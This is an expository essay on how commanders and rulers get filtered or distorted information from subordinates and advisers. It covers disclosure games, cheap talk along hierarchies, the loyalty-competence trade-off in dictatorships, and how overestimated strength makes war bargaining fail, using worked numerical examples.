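Suppose every brigade takes a test on which all scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely. If the general treated a missing score as average, every colonel whose brigade scored above 50 would report it. The remaining brigades would then average 25, so every colonel with a score above 25 would report it too. The rest would then average 12.5, and so on. In the end, only the colonel of the worst brigade would have nothing to gain by reporting. So a general who receives no score should assume the lowest one, and if colonels know she will, nearly all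 of them will report their scores.

This depends on her knowing that the record exists. In a 1985 paper on what company managers disclose to investors, the accounting researcher Ronald Dye considered what happens when a record may not exist. If only half of the brigades have taken the test, a colonel with a bad score can say nothing and hope she assumes his brigade wasn't tested.

A general has 200 brigades, of which 100 have taken the test. The untested brigades would average 50 points if tested. About 41 of the colonels with scores have fewer than about 41 points and hide their scores, which average 21. The general therefore hears nothing about roughly 141 brigades. Together they average about 41, so she should give each of them that rating. Given that rating, a colonel with 45 points does better by showing his score, while one with 35 does better by hiding it.

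To find the cut-off for other cases, write *h* for the chance that a result exists and *t* for the cut-off, on a scale from 0 to 1. Silence must be worth exactly *t* on average, which gives

*t* = √(1 − *h*) / (1 + √(1 − *h*)).

If half of the brigades have taken the test, scores below about 41 out of 100 stay hidden. The cutoff falls to about 24 if 90 per cent have taken it, and to about 9 if 99 per cent have. So if the general has even a small doubt about whether a brigade took the test, its commander can hide the worst results, which the general most needs to see.

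Her rating of 41 is right on average for the silent brigades but wrong for almost every one of them. A brigade that scored 5 gets the same rating as an untested brigade that would have scored 90. If she marks silent brigades down further to punish the colonels who are hiding something, she will also underrate more brigades whose colonels have nothing to hide.

A general also has to be suspicious enough to reason this way, and many people are not. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player knew a number and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the other had to guess it. Players revealed favourable numbers and held back less favourable ones. The guessers were not sceptical enough about the hidden numbers, at least without repeated feedback. Players with bad numbers were broadly right about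 how the guessers would react, so keeping quiet made sense. Everybody in this game knew that a number existed. A general who is unsure whether anyone ran a test has more reason to be optimistic, so her colonels have more to gain by keeping quiet.

The theory also assumes that nobody can forge a record, but Wong and Gerras heard of invented inspection results. A general who cannot tell real results from invented ones is again relying on cheap talk, meaning claims that cannot be verified.

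### Bad news that has to pass through several people

In a large army, the colonels' reports reach the general through other officers rather than directly, and each of those officers can soften the news or leave it out. Gordon Tullock, an economist and former diplomat, compared this in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) to the party game in which each player whispers a message to the next. Downs gave an example with seven levels of officials, each of whom passes on half of what he receives. After six steps, one sixty-fourth of the information reaches the top. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because nobody at the top could read everything, but officials also choose what to cut with their own interests in mind.

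The losses matter most when a leader treats the absence of bad news as good news. Suppose a general has a hundred units and thirty of them are not ready. Bad news about a unit has to pass through four officers, and each passes it on 70 per cent of the time. The chance that it reaches her is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. So she learns of roughly seven of the thirty unready units and hears nothing about the other twenty-three.

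She also hears nothing about the seventy units that are ready, so twenty-three of the ninety-three units with no bad news, or about 25 per cent, are unready. Before any reports came in, she should have estimated a 30 per cent chance that a given unit was unready. Hearing no bad news about a unit should lower her estimate only to about 25 per cent, but if she trusts the chain of command completely, she will lower it to zero.

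None of these officers needs to think of himself as dishonest. If each passed on bad news 90 per cent of the time, about a third of it would still never reach the leader, and 13 per cent of the units with no reported problems would be unready.

A sceptical general can easily correct too little. She works with her immediate staff every day and may know that they pass on about 70 per cent of the bad news they receive. If she corrects for them alone, she will conclude that 11 per cent of the silent units are unready (nine out of seventy-nine), which is less than half the true figure of 25 per cent. To do better, she would need to know the habits of officers she seldom meets. Even if she knew the true figure, she would not know which twenty-three of the ninety-three silent units cannot fight.

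This calculation assumes that each officer passes on a fixed share of the bad news. Officers who think about the consequences may behave differently. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, extended Crawford and Sobel's model to a chain of people who all want to influence the final decision. They looked first at equilibria in which nobody chooses a message at random. In these, people in the middle can never improve the information that reaches the top, and their order in the chain makes no difference.

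If a staff officer relays the colonel's grade of "poor" or "good" to the general, and shares the colonel's bias of 0.1, he passes it on unchanged. When he hears "poor", he expects 15 per cent of the vehicles to work and wants the general to plan on 25. That is closer to the 15 she would plan on after hearing "poor" than to the 65 she would plan on after hearing "good". He also passes on "good" unchanged, as would any number of officers with the same bias. But an officer with a bias of 0.3 who hears "poor" wants her to plan on 45 per cent, which is closer to 65, so he changes the grade to "good". The general knows his bias and therefore ignores both messages, wherever he is in the chain.

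In this example, a long chain of moderately biased officers loses no more information than the colonel's bias alone would, but a single strongly biased officer ruins the reports even in a short one. Tullock and Downs expected every extra level to do harm. They are probably right about carelessness, lack of time and reluctance to carry bad news, whose effects build up from level to level. When officers shade their reports on purpose, the bias of the most biased officer may matter more than the number of levels.

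### When a deputy improves what the leader hears

Ambrus and colleagues also found that neither result holds once people in the middle can choose at random which messages to pass on. A deputy who withholds some good reports can then leave the general better informed.

Suppose the colonel's bias is 0.3, so if he reported directly to the general, he could tell her nothing. Instead, his reports go through a cautious deputy, who wants her to plan on about 9 points less than the truth. The colonel claims "good" if more than 22 per cent of his vehicles work. The deputy passes on half of these claims and changes the rest to "poor". When the general hears "good", she plans on 61 per cent of the vehicles working. When she hears "poor", she plans on 43 per cent, because she knows that the deputy reports many decent brigades as "poor".

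A "poor" report now does a weak colonel little harm. If 10 per cent of his vehicles work, he would like the general to plan on 40 per cent. She plans on 43 per cent after a "poor" report and 61 after a "good" one, so he prefers to report honestly. When a colonel claims "good", the deputy expects 61 per cent of the vehicles to work but would like the general to plan on 52. He does not mind whether he passes the claim on, because 52 is halfway between 43 and 61.

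The general's typical error falls only from 0.289 to 0.275, and the deputy has to suppress exactly half of the good claims, although he has no reason to prefer that share to any other. The example therefore shows that such a deputy can help, but it gives a general little reason to look for one. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, which considers a minister, a senior official and a junior one, likewise concludes that a senior official with the opposite bias can help the minister learn more from the junior.

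Random communication errors can serve the same purpose as the deputy. Blume and colleagues show that if messages sometimes get garbled at random, both sides can be better off for almost any level of bias in the standard model. They trace the idea to the game theorist Roger Myerson, who described a player with a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. If no pigeon comes, the listener cannot tell whether it got lost or was never sent. This makes silence safer for the sender and a message more credible when it arrives.

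The case for a well-chosen deputy is stronger when people can commit to rules for what they will report. *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (Mahzoon, 2022) studies a chain in which each person openly commits to such a rule before anyone knows the facts, and the leader then makes a yes-or-no decision. In this model, only a few people in the chain determine what she learns, and she can make sure that one of them is on her side by choosing the right person to report directly to her (the "vice president").

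Suppose thirty brigades out of a hundred are ready. The colonels want to attack whether or not their brigades are ready, but the general will attack with a brigade only if she is at least 60 per cent sure that it is. The colonels' best rule is to report all thirty ready brigades as ready, along with twenty of the unready ones. Thirty of the fifty "ready" reports are then correct, which is just enough to persuade her. She gains nothing from the reports, because at exactly 60 per cent she is indifferent between attacking and staying put.

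Now the general appoints a deputy who will support an attack only if he is 90 per cent sure. He would suppress reports that are right only 60 per cent of the time, so the colonels have to be more selective. They report the thirty ready brigades as ready, along with only about three unready ones. The general then attacks with about three unready brigades instead of twenty, although she is no more sceptical than before.

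The deputy should therefore be harder to convince than the general, but not impossible. A deputy who opposed every attack would withhold every report, and the general would learn nothing. Unlike in the simpler cheap-talk equilibria, the order of the chain also matters a great deal here. If an officer who always wants to attack came between the deputy and the general, that officer could mix unready brigades back into the reports. The deputy would expect this and pass on nothing.

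*Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2022) analyses similar chains from the point of view of the person at the bottom. A single intermediary never helps that person, but a second one may, which is consistent with what happens to the colonels here.

Mahzoon's result depends heavily on the colonels' commitment to their rule. Without it, a colonel who had promised to report only three unready brigades as ready would want to add a few more once the deputy trusted him. Standing orders and fixed test standards may help hold colonels to their rule, but the officers in Wong and Gerras's study often ignored the many rules they had.

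### Honest people, repeated dealings and laboratory tests

Real officers differ from the ones in these models, who lie whenever it benefits them, report once and reason perfectly. Some people are honest even when lying would benefit them. Colonels report every month, so a superior can sometimes compare what they said with what happened. And some leaders recognise a false report that others would believe.

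Blume and colleagues review several attempts to add such people to the theory. In a model by Wojciech Olszewski, some speakers always tell the truth, and the others want to pass for truth-tellers. If the others want this badly enough, they reveal everything. In another model, by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken, the listener does not know how biased the speaker is. Unbiased speakers can then reveal sufficiently bad news exactly, but not good news, because a biased speaker might have sent the same good report. An honest colonel would therefore have more trouble being believed when the brigade is strong than when it is weak.

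Laboratory experiments give a better idea of how far ordinary people depart from the theory. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) reports a game in which one player saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it to another, who then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the true number, and the sender earned most if the receiver overshot it by a fixed amount. As Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts, messages became less informative as that amount grew. But they were still more informative, and receivers relied on them more, than the theory allows.

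When senders wanted receivers to guess 4 too high, their messages should in theory have conveyed nothing. But when the message was "5", the true number was 1 in 44 per cent of cases and 5 in 29 per cent, and it averaged 3.25. Some senders seem to have added 4 to the true number, while others seem to have reported it honestly. A receiver who believed the message would have guessed 5, about 2 too high on average, and one who subtracted the full 4 would have guessed 1, about 2 too low. Discounting did help these receivers, but the right discount depended on how many senders were honest.

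Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, suspected that players reveal too much because experimenters make them send numbers, which makes it hard to be vague. So they let some senders write whatever they liked. The hidden number ran from −100 to 100, and the correlation between it and the receivers' choices was 0.47 when senders picked a number and 0.64 when they wrote freely. Contrary to the suspicion, senders conveyed more in their own words, although they also received most of the extra money. With only 74 participants in six sessions, the size of the difference is uncertain. But the pattern suggests that a general may learn more from talking with a colonel than from reading a form the colonel filled in, and that the colonel may gain more from the conversation than the general does.

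If people in these games tell the truth simply because they dislike lying, a leader can count on some honesty even after she starts to discount reports. But Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, found that the vast majority of truthful behaviour in their strategic game was also the best response to what players believed about their opponents. Such honesty may not last once people expect listeners to discount what they say. *Cheap Talk Games*, a replication with Taiwanese participants, also found that players revealed more than theory predicts, but they came closer to the theory in a simpler version with three possible numbers instead of five. Some of the extra honesty may therefore come from difficulty in working out how to lie well, and an officer who has written reports for twenty years has probably overcome that difficulty.

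Discounting was also easier in these experiments than it is in an army. Receivers knew exactly how far the sender wanted them to overshoot, and they knew that the sender had seen the true number. A general has to guess at both. She may not learn much from experience either, since Cai and Wang saw no clear learning in a session of 31 rounds. To learn at all, she would need to find out what her brigades could really do, and she may never get the chance in peacetime.

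## Why would a ruler choose advisers who inform him badly?

Unlike a general with a secure job, a dictator may have a lot to lose from well-informed advisers, because the adviser who best understands when her regime is weak also knows best when to desert it. The dictator may therefore settle for an adviser who knows less, even though she wants the truth and would make good use of it.

### The dictator's dilemma

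A ruler whom people fear cannot learn much from their praise. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, points out that dictators cannot know whether people worship them sincerely or only because they have to. His example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. The Greek cities that held music contests began sending him every prize for the lyre, and he announced that only the Greeks really listened to music. Since he received the prizes however he played, he could not use them to judge his playing.

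Wintrobe concluded that a dictator's power gives him reason to feel insecure, because the more his subjects fear him, the less they say against him and the less he knows about what they think. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Nicolae Ceauşescu, Romania's communist ruler. In 1968 he denounced the invasion of Czechoslovakia before tens of thousands of cheering people in Bucharest. In late 1989, four days before his death, he spoke in the same square to condemn unrest in another city. Party officials had gathered the crowd, but it jeered him, and the video shows his shock.

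Gehlbach and colleagues doubt, however, that repression always makes a ruler less secure. It hides discontent, but it also gives her security forces that can stop a revolt. Their mathematical model includes both effects. To illustrate it with an invented example, suppose 40 per cent of rulers are popular. Crowds always cheer a popular ruler, and they also cheer an unpopular one if they are frightened enough. The opposition sees the same crowds as the ruler, and rebels if it thinks the chance that she is unpopular is more than 20 per cent. She can prevent a revolt by calling out her forces. Doing so reduces the value of power to her, but by less in a repressive regime, which already maintains those forces.

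| Regime | Unpopular rulers whom crowds cheer | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | Cost of calling out the forces | What happens after cheering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 87% | 90% | no revolt, no forces |
| Harsh | 50% | 57% | 50% | she gambles, the opposition rebels |
| Very harsh | 90% | 43% | 10% | she calls out the forces |

In the mild regime, cheering is usually sincere and everyone can stay at home. In the harsh regime, the ruler could keep half the value of power for certain by calling out her forces. She does slightly better on average by leaving them at home and relying on her 57 per cent chance of being popular, but 43 per cent of the time she loses everything, as Ceauşescu did. In the very harsh regime, she learns almost nothing from cheering, but she gives up so little by using her forces that she always calls them out and always survives. The worst-informed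 ruler is therefore as safe as the best-informed, because she hardly needs the information, and only the ruler of the harsh regime risks losing power.

The ruler of the harsh regime has the most use for better information. Gehlbach and colleagues suggest that she could hold partly free elections, since winning one may convince the opposition that she is popular. She could also appoint someone to find out privately how strong her enemies are, but then she would have to trust him with the answer.

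### Why a well-informed adviser is dangerous

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, analyses the danger that a ruler's best-informed advisers are also the most able to profit from betraying him. Gehlbach has described it on his blog as the first model of this trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

*The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on dictatorship, gives a simplified version. A ruler asks her adviser whether a plot against her is serious. Every adviser recognises a serious plot, but less able advisers also raise the alarm over harmless plots. The plotters offer the adviser a bribe to join them. If he joins and the plot fails, the ruler punishes him, but if it succeeds, she no longer can.

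An able adviser can tell when a plot is serious, so a small bribe will win him over to it. A poor adviser also mistakes many doomed plots for serious ones, so he would need a much larger bribe to take the risk. He therefore stays loyal, even if he likes the ruler no better than the able adviser does.

In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called the 2011 version a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise estimates. The same caution applies to its successor.

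### When does the adviser betray the ruler?

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) extends the theory to advisers who can miss real dangers as well as imagine false ones. In each crisis, the ruler is vulnerable with probability *q*. She can choose a safe policy, which always keeps her in power but involves some loss, or a risky one, which avoids that loss but removes her from power if she is vulnerable. For example, she might keep her best regiments in the capital (safe) or send them to the border (risky).

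A ruler does not know whether she is vulnerable, so she appoints an adviser whose private finding is right with probability *θ*. She can choose any *θ* from 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing, to 100 per cent. She then follows his advice.

An adviser who finds that the ruler is safe tells her so, because he would gain nothing from a false alarm. If he finds that she is in danger and tells her, she takes the safe policy, survives, and pays him a wage *w*. If he instead tells her that she is safe, she takes the risky policy. If he was right about the danger, she falls and her successor gives him a reward *R*. If he was wrong, she survives, discovers that he lied, and punishes him, reducing his payoff by *π*.

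Suppose *q* is 0.3, the wage *w* is 1, the punishment *π* is 10, and the adviser is 90 per cent accurate. In 100 crises, the ruler is vulnerable 30 times. The adviser recognises 27 of these dangers and sees another 7 that do not exist. If he lied every time he saw danger, he would receive *R* instead of his wage in the 27 real cases. In the 7 false ones he would be punished instead of receiving his wage, losing 11 each time. He would gain 27 × (*R* − 1) and lose 7 × 11, so lying benefits him only if *R* is more than about 3.85.

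For any set of numbers, he stays loyal if

*R* ≤ *w* + [(1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*) / (*qθ*)] × (*w* + *π*).

The *w* on its own is the wage that the opposition has to match. The fraction in square brackets is the number of false alarms for each real one, here 7/27, and *w* + *π* is what an adviser who has betrayed the ruler loses if the alarm is false. A better adviser has fewer false alarms, so the opposition can win him over with a smaller reward. A perfect adviser has none, so any reward above his wage is enough. The ruler cannot deter him with a harsher punishment, because he lies only when he knows that she will fall.

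The ruler does not know what reward the opposition would give her adviser. Suppose the reward averages 2 and follows an exponential distribution, in which small rewards are common and large ones rare. The reward then exceeds 1 for 61 per cent of advisers and 3.85 for 15 per cent. The table shows what happens in a hundred crises.

| Adviser's accuracy | Reward needed to win him over | Dangers he misses | Dangers he hides | Times she loses power | Times she takes the safe policy |
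|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 0 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 11.8 |
| 95% | 2.4 | 1.5 | 8.8 | 10.3 | 22.1 |
| 90% | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 29.0 |
| 85% | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 33.7 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 41.9 |
| 50% | 26.7 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 50.0 |

A ruler has an 18 per cent chance of losing power with a perfectly informed adviser, but a 7 per cent chance with one who is 90 per cent accurate. The safest adviser is about 85 per cent accurate, so even a ruler who cared only about safety would want someone fairly well informed. If the punishment for betrayal were 1 instead of 10, the safest adviser would be only about 71 per cent accurate.

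A larger wage would also help. With a wage of 5, a perfectly informed adviser would bring the ruler down in only 2.5% of crises. Egorov and Sonin treat the wage and the punishment as fixed, so their model does not explain why a rich dictator would not pay an able adviser more. They do consider a ruler who appoints two advisers. To betray him, each adviser has to count on the other to notice the danger and lie about it too. This makes betrayal riskier, so the ruler can appoint better advisers.

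### Why frightened rulers hire worse advisers

The ruler also cares about the loss she takes under the safe policy, and less accurate advisers make her incur it more often. Her choice of adviser therefore depends on the stakes, meaning how much better off she is in power than out of it. If the stakes are 3.4 times that loss, her best adviser is about 90 per cent accurate. If they are 9 times the loss, perhaps because her enemies would execute her if she fell from power, her best adviser is about 87 per cent accurate. Egorov and Sonin prove that higher stakes lead to less competent advisers throughout the range their model covers.

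That range covers stakes high enough that a ruler without an adviser would always play safe, but low enough that taking advice is still better than always playing safe. With these numbers, the stakes must be between about 3.3 and 10.9 times the cost of the safe policy. A ruler with even more to lose should consult nobody and take the safe policy in every crisis, rather than hire a worse adviser.

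In the example, the ruler's chance of losing power in a crisis falls from 6.8 to 6.2 per cent as the stakes rise from 3.4 to 9, because she has chosen her adviser to reduce it. Egorov and Sonin write the opposite, that less competent advisers eventually make a fatal policy mistake more likely. The ruler in the example makes more mistakes overall (14.8 per hundred crises instead of 13.1), but all the additional ones are unnecessary precautions. A ruler with more to lose will always give up something else to make losing less likely, so the fall does not depend on these particular numbers.

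Starting a disastrous war is a different mistake from taking an unnecessary precaution, so Egorov and Sonin need a further step to explain decisions such as Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait or Vladimir Putin's of Ukraine. They argue this step in words rather than derive it. An adviser chosen because he is a poor judge of plots will probably also judge other things poorly, such as whether the army can win. If his accuracy is the same on every subject, the more frightened ruler's adviser would get 13 in 100 such questions wrong, compared with 10 or 11 for the other ruler's adviser. This is plausible, but an adviser who understands little about court politics may still know a great deal about military matters.

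### How repression raises the stakes

Egorov and Sonin also explain why some rulers have much more to lose than others. In their longer model, the winner of each struggle for power decides whether to execute the loser. An executed rival cannot come back, and the next period may pass without a challenger. But the execution also gives the winner a reputation for killing rivals. If she later loses power, the new ruler will probably execute her, since she might otherwise return and execute him. Because her life is now at stake, she hires advisers who are less able and less likely to betray her.

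Losing power was less dangerous in nineteenth-century Mexico. Egorov and Sonin count 54 leaders, 17 of whom held the post more than once. General Santa Anna returned to power at least five times. A ruler who can expect exile and a chance to return has less reason to fear an able minister.

Whether rulers spare their rivals depends on what they expect from each other. If everyone expects the next winner to execute the loser, whether or not the loser spared rivals in the past, then sparing a rival doesn't improve a ruler's own chance of being spared, so everyone executes. This equilibrium always exists. Under some conditions there is also a peaceful equilibrium, in which rulers who have never executed anyone spare rivals who haven't either. It exists under a wider range of conditions when execution is a greater loss and when repression does less to prevent new challenges. Advisers in the peaceful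 equilibrium are at least as competent as those in the violent one.

Egorov and Sonin describe repression and bad decisions as reinforcing each other, but in their model a ruler's advisers get worse only once, after she first executes a rival. Where everybody expects executions, even a new ruler who has executed nobody starts with poor advisers. So the familiar decline from brilliant advisers to loyalists happens only where rulers sometimes execute rivals and sometimes spare them. In their earlier model, from 2015, repression could become more likely with each execution, but the odds of winning a struggle were fixed and did not depend on advisers.

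### Evidence from Chinese appointments

If the theory is right, we would expect rulers to remove able subordinates when they have more reason to fear them. In *Mao's last revolution*, Bai and Zhou (2019) tested this with biographies of Chinese Communist Party Central Committee members from 1945 to 1982. They found that during the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of purges from 1966 to 1976, competent members lost their places to mediocre ones. They suggest that able subordinates became less useful to Mao once the new regime was secure.

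An earlier conference paper on the same data, *Mao's Last Revolution*, put more weight on fear. It argued that consolidating the regime had given Mao more to lose, so he came to see able officials as challengers rather than helpers. It also ruled out two other explanations, Mao's decline and changes in ideology. A ruler whose regime has become secure might well have both motives, since he has more to lose and needs less help. But only fear of betrayal supports the theory that he would choose worse advisers to protect himself.

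Bai and Zhou also found that capable young officials were especially likely to lose their places. They think this may be because such officials could hope for a job under Mao's successor and so put less effort into loyalty. This explanation is closer to a rival theory by Zakharov. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016) describes a subordinate who decides how loyal to be while also doing another job, such as running the economy. A mediocre official has poorer prospects under the next ruler, so he works harder to keep this one in power. He may be well informed about the ruler's enemies, whereas in Egorov and Sonin's theory he is loyal because he cannot judge when betrayal is safe. If Zakharov is right, a ruler who prefers mediocre officials need not be badly informed about threats to her, though those officials may still do their other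 work badly.

Egorov and Sonin's survey describes the political scientist Daniel Mattingly's study of 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army. When the regime's main worry shifted from foreign threats to domestic ones, it appointed more politically loyal officers and fewer with combat experience. Fear of betrayal would produce this pattern, but a government that expects no foreign war also has less need for combat experience, whether or not it fears its generals.

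Egorov and Sonin describe a 2015 study of Chinese politicians by Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim in two ways. In their article on Putin, they list it among the studies that confirm the trade-off. In their survey, they say it showed how the Communist Party after Mao avoided the trap by rotating officials between jobs and promoting them within the party. These descriptions could both be fair if the trade-off is real but the party noticed it and found a way round it, which would mean that dictatorships can manage it. In the survey, they also cite evidence that nepotism plays a major role in promotions at the very top of the party, so the solution may not have reached the people who advise the leader.

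All three studies come from one country, and they measure whom the regime appointed rather than what its leader believed. They give fair support to the idea that rulers sometimes sacrifice competence for loyalty. They do not test whether those rulers then received worse information about their own strength.

### Treason and flattery

The adviser in Egorov and Sonin's model wants the ruler to fall, so he tells her that she is safe. A yes man might say the same, but he wants her to stay in power and to think well of him. The officer in Prendergast's model repeats his supervisor's opinion to earn a bonus and has nothing to gain from her defeat.

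A historian could try to tell traitors from flatterers by looking at what happened to them afterwards. Traitors should do well under the new regime, while flatterers should fall with the old one or, if it survives, stay in favour until their mistake comes to light. Egorov and Sonin concede that the disasters they cite, from Nicholas II's entry into the First World War to Putin's invasion, did not come from treason. They blame inner circles that failed to warn the rulers. Their model may help to explain why such people were in the inner circle, but not why they kept quiet or gave bad advice.

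Fear of punishment is one possible reason, although punishment keeps advisers honest in the model. There the ruler eventually learns what her adviser found, so she can punish him for lying but not for an honest mistake. Real rulers often see only that something went badly. *Rulers and Generals* (Kedziora and Stone, 2009) analyses a general who learns privately whether conditions favour an attack. His finding is reliable if he is competent and worthless if he is not, and neither he nor the ruler is sure whether he is competent. The ruler judges him by the results and may replace him.

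Kedziora and Stone describe a general who may stop using what he knows if losing his command would mean prison or death. If the ruler thinks the general is better than his likely replacement, the general refuses to attack even when conditions are good, because a defeat could cost him that reputation. If the ruler thinks he is worse, he attacks even when conditions are bad, because only a victory can save him. So a ruler who punishes failure severely can appoint an expert and still get no benefit from his expertise. This general decides on attacks rather than reporting to the ruler, but an adviser in the same position would have similar reasons to ignore his own evidence.

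Some rulers do keep able subordinates. A ruler who might lose a war to a foreign enemy needs generals who can fight, and she may fear that enemy more than she fears them. Egorov and Sonin mention a model by R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev in which the ruler appoints the most competent general available and controls him by giving him too little money, so she gets good advice but has a weaker army.

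Francisco Franco, the dictator of Spain, appointed competent reformers late in his rule, and their changes of 1957 to 1959 laid the foundation for the country's rapid economic growth. Egorov and Sonin say this fits their theory because repression had fallen drastically beforehand. It fits the general idea but not their model, in which a ruler who has repressed her opponents can never lose the reputation for it. Under that model, Franco's past should have kept his stakes high and led him to choose poor advisers until he died. His appointments make more sense if rulers choose advisers according to how threatened they feel at the time, so that even a dictator with a brutal past may tolerate able people once he feels safe.

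## How does a false picture of one's own strength lead to bluffing and war?

A general who thinks that nine of her ten brigades are ready will demand more from a neighbouring country than one who knows that only five are, and she will be more willing to attack if it refuses. Whether this ends in war depends on how wrong she is, what the neighbour knows about her army, and how it interprets her threats.

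### Three kinds of bluff

A general who claims nine ready brigades when she has five is bluffing knowingly if she is lying, and unknowingly if she believes a false count from her staff. If she knows the true number, she may deceive her own diplomats and senior officers as well as the neighbour, perhaps because officials talk to foreigners or might desert her if they thought her weak.

| | Senior officials believe | The leader believes | Brigades ready |
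|---|---|---|---|
| True claim | nine | nine | nine |
| Unknowing bluff | nine | nine | five |
| Bluff that also fools officials | nine | five | five |
| Ordinary knowing bluff | five | five | five |

The neighbour hears "nine" in every case. If the general and her staff know the claim is false, a spy on the staff could expose the bluff. If she has fooled her staff too, their private conversations will support the claim, and only somebody very close to her could give it away. If the bluff is unknowing, nobody at the top knows the claim is false, so the neighbour would have to reach the colonels or look at the vehicles.

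A neighbour that knows a leader's army is weak may still misjudge her. It will probably assume that she knows this too and decide that her threat is empty, as some analysts decided about Russia's build-up around Ukraine in 2022. But if she believes her army is strong, she may carry out the threat.

Actions are also more likely to expose a leader who is lying about her strength than one who is mistaken about it. Fearon points out that words alone prove little, so leaders try to show that they are serious by mobilising troops or staking their reputation at home. Such a step is informative only if a weaker or less determined state might be unwilling to take it. A general who knows she is bluffing may hesitate to mobilise, since she could end up in a war she expects to lose. A general who wrongly believes she has nine brigades doesn't have this worry. Her mobilisation correctly shows that she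 is willing to fight, but the neighbour may wrongly take it as evidence that she can win.

### How large an error rules out a deal?

Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should usually be a settlement that both would prefer to war. Fearon shows this with a simple model. Countries A and B dispute a territory, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A wins with probability *p*. Fighting brings A losses equal to a share *c* of the territory's value, and B losses equal to a share *d*. A can therefore expect *p* − *c* from a war and should accept any larger share in peace. B should let A have anything up to *p* + *d*.

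Suppose the general leads country A, her true chance of winning is 0.4, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory by fighting. Any split that gives A between 0.3 and 0.5 of the territory is then better for both countries than war. But if her staff convinces her that her chance is 0.7, she will want at least 0.6, and B, which knows her true chance, will not offer more than 0.5.

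| Chance of winning she believes in | Least she will accept | Most B will concede | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (true) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | only 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | none |

If she overestimates her chance of winning by *e*, she will accept no less than *p* + *e* − *c*, while B will still offer no more than *p* + *d*. No deal is possible once *e* exceeds the two sides' combined costs, *c* + *d*, which are 0.2 in this example.

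The formula measures the costs of war relative to the stakes. If the countries were arguing over a village worth a quarter as much, the same war would cost each of them 0.4 of its value, and an error of 0.3 would still leave plenty of possible deals. But a staff that exaggerates her chances may well play down the costs too. If she thinks war would cost her only 0.02 in the original dispute, overestimating her chance of winning by just over 0.12 is enough to rule out a deal.

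An error smaller than the two sides' combined costs of fighting can also start a war. In the bargaining game that Fearon analyses, one side makes a demand and the other, B, either accepts it or fights. A general who knows that her chance of winning is 0.4 demands a 0.5 share of what is in dispute and gets it. If she thinks her chance is 0.5, she expects B to give up 0.6 and demands that, so B fights, although she would have settled for 0.4. More rounds of bargaining might prevent that war, but no negotiator could help once the error exceeds the combined costs.

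The risk of war arises when the general overestimates her army and B has a more accurate estimate. If B shared her error and thought that A had a 0.7 chance of winning, it would concede up to 0.8, so there would be no war and she would get far more than her army could have won. Underestimating her army doesn't lead her into war in this model either, though she may give territory away.

Fearon illustrates clashing estimates with the war that Japan started against Russia in 1904 and won. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. If "almost certainly" means 90 per cent, the two estimates add up to 140 per cent, so combined costs of less than 40 per cent of the stakes would have left no deal that both sides preferred to war. The Tsar and his advisers did not want a war, but they refused to make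 real concessions because they thought Japan would not dare to attack.

Japanese intelligence had given Japan's leaders a clear picture of Russia's strengths and weaknesses in north-east Asia, so they may have understood the Tsar's forces there better than he did. His officers had not necessarily misled him, since most European observers, who did not receive his officers' reports, also expected Russia to win.

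In Fearon's account, two sides could each gain from an honest exchange of information about their strength, but each also has reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or to hide it to preserve a surprise attack. According to Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the two sides have different information about the balance of power. Filtered reports make matters worse, because even a general who sincerely wanted to reveal her true strength would pass on the false figure her subordinates gave her.

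A little statistical evidence links bad advisers to conflict. Radtke (2014), in *War is Bad Advice*, a set of slides with preliminary results, used data on 2,052 defence ministers who served between 1945 and 2000. Countries whose defence minister was a crony of the leader started more militarised disputes, and so did countries with purges. Once Radtke controlled for cronies and purges, how personalist the regime was no longer made a clear difference. He argues that incompetent or frightened advisers make leaders too optimistic, which closes off possible deals. But he did not measure what anybody believed, and a leader inclined to start disputes may also prefer to appoint cronies.

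### When the leader's own officials want war

In Fearon's model, leaders know how strong their own side is. Davis (2021) drops that assumption in *War as an Internal Information Problem*, a preliminary draft. In his model, only an intelligence agency and the opponent know how strong country A is. Davis admits that it is implausible for the opponent to know more than A's leader, but the assumption lets him show that ignorance inside one country is enough to cause a war.

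In an example with invented numbers, A's army is equally likely to be strong, middling or weak, and war costs each side 10 per cent of the territory's value.

| A's army | Chance of winning | Most B will concede |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 75% | 85% |
| Middling | 50% | 60% |
| Weak | 0% | 10% |

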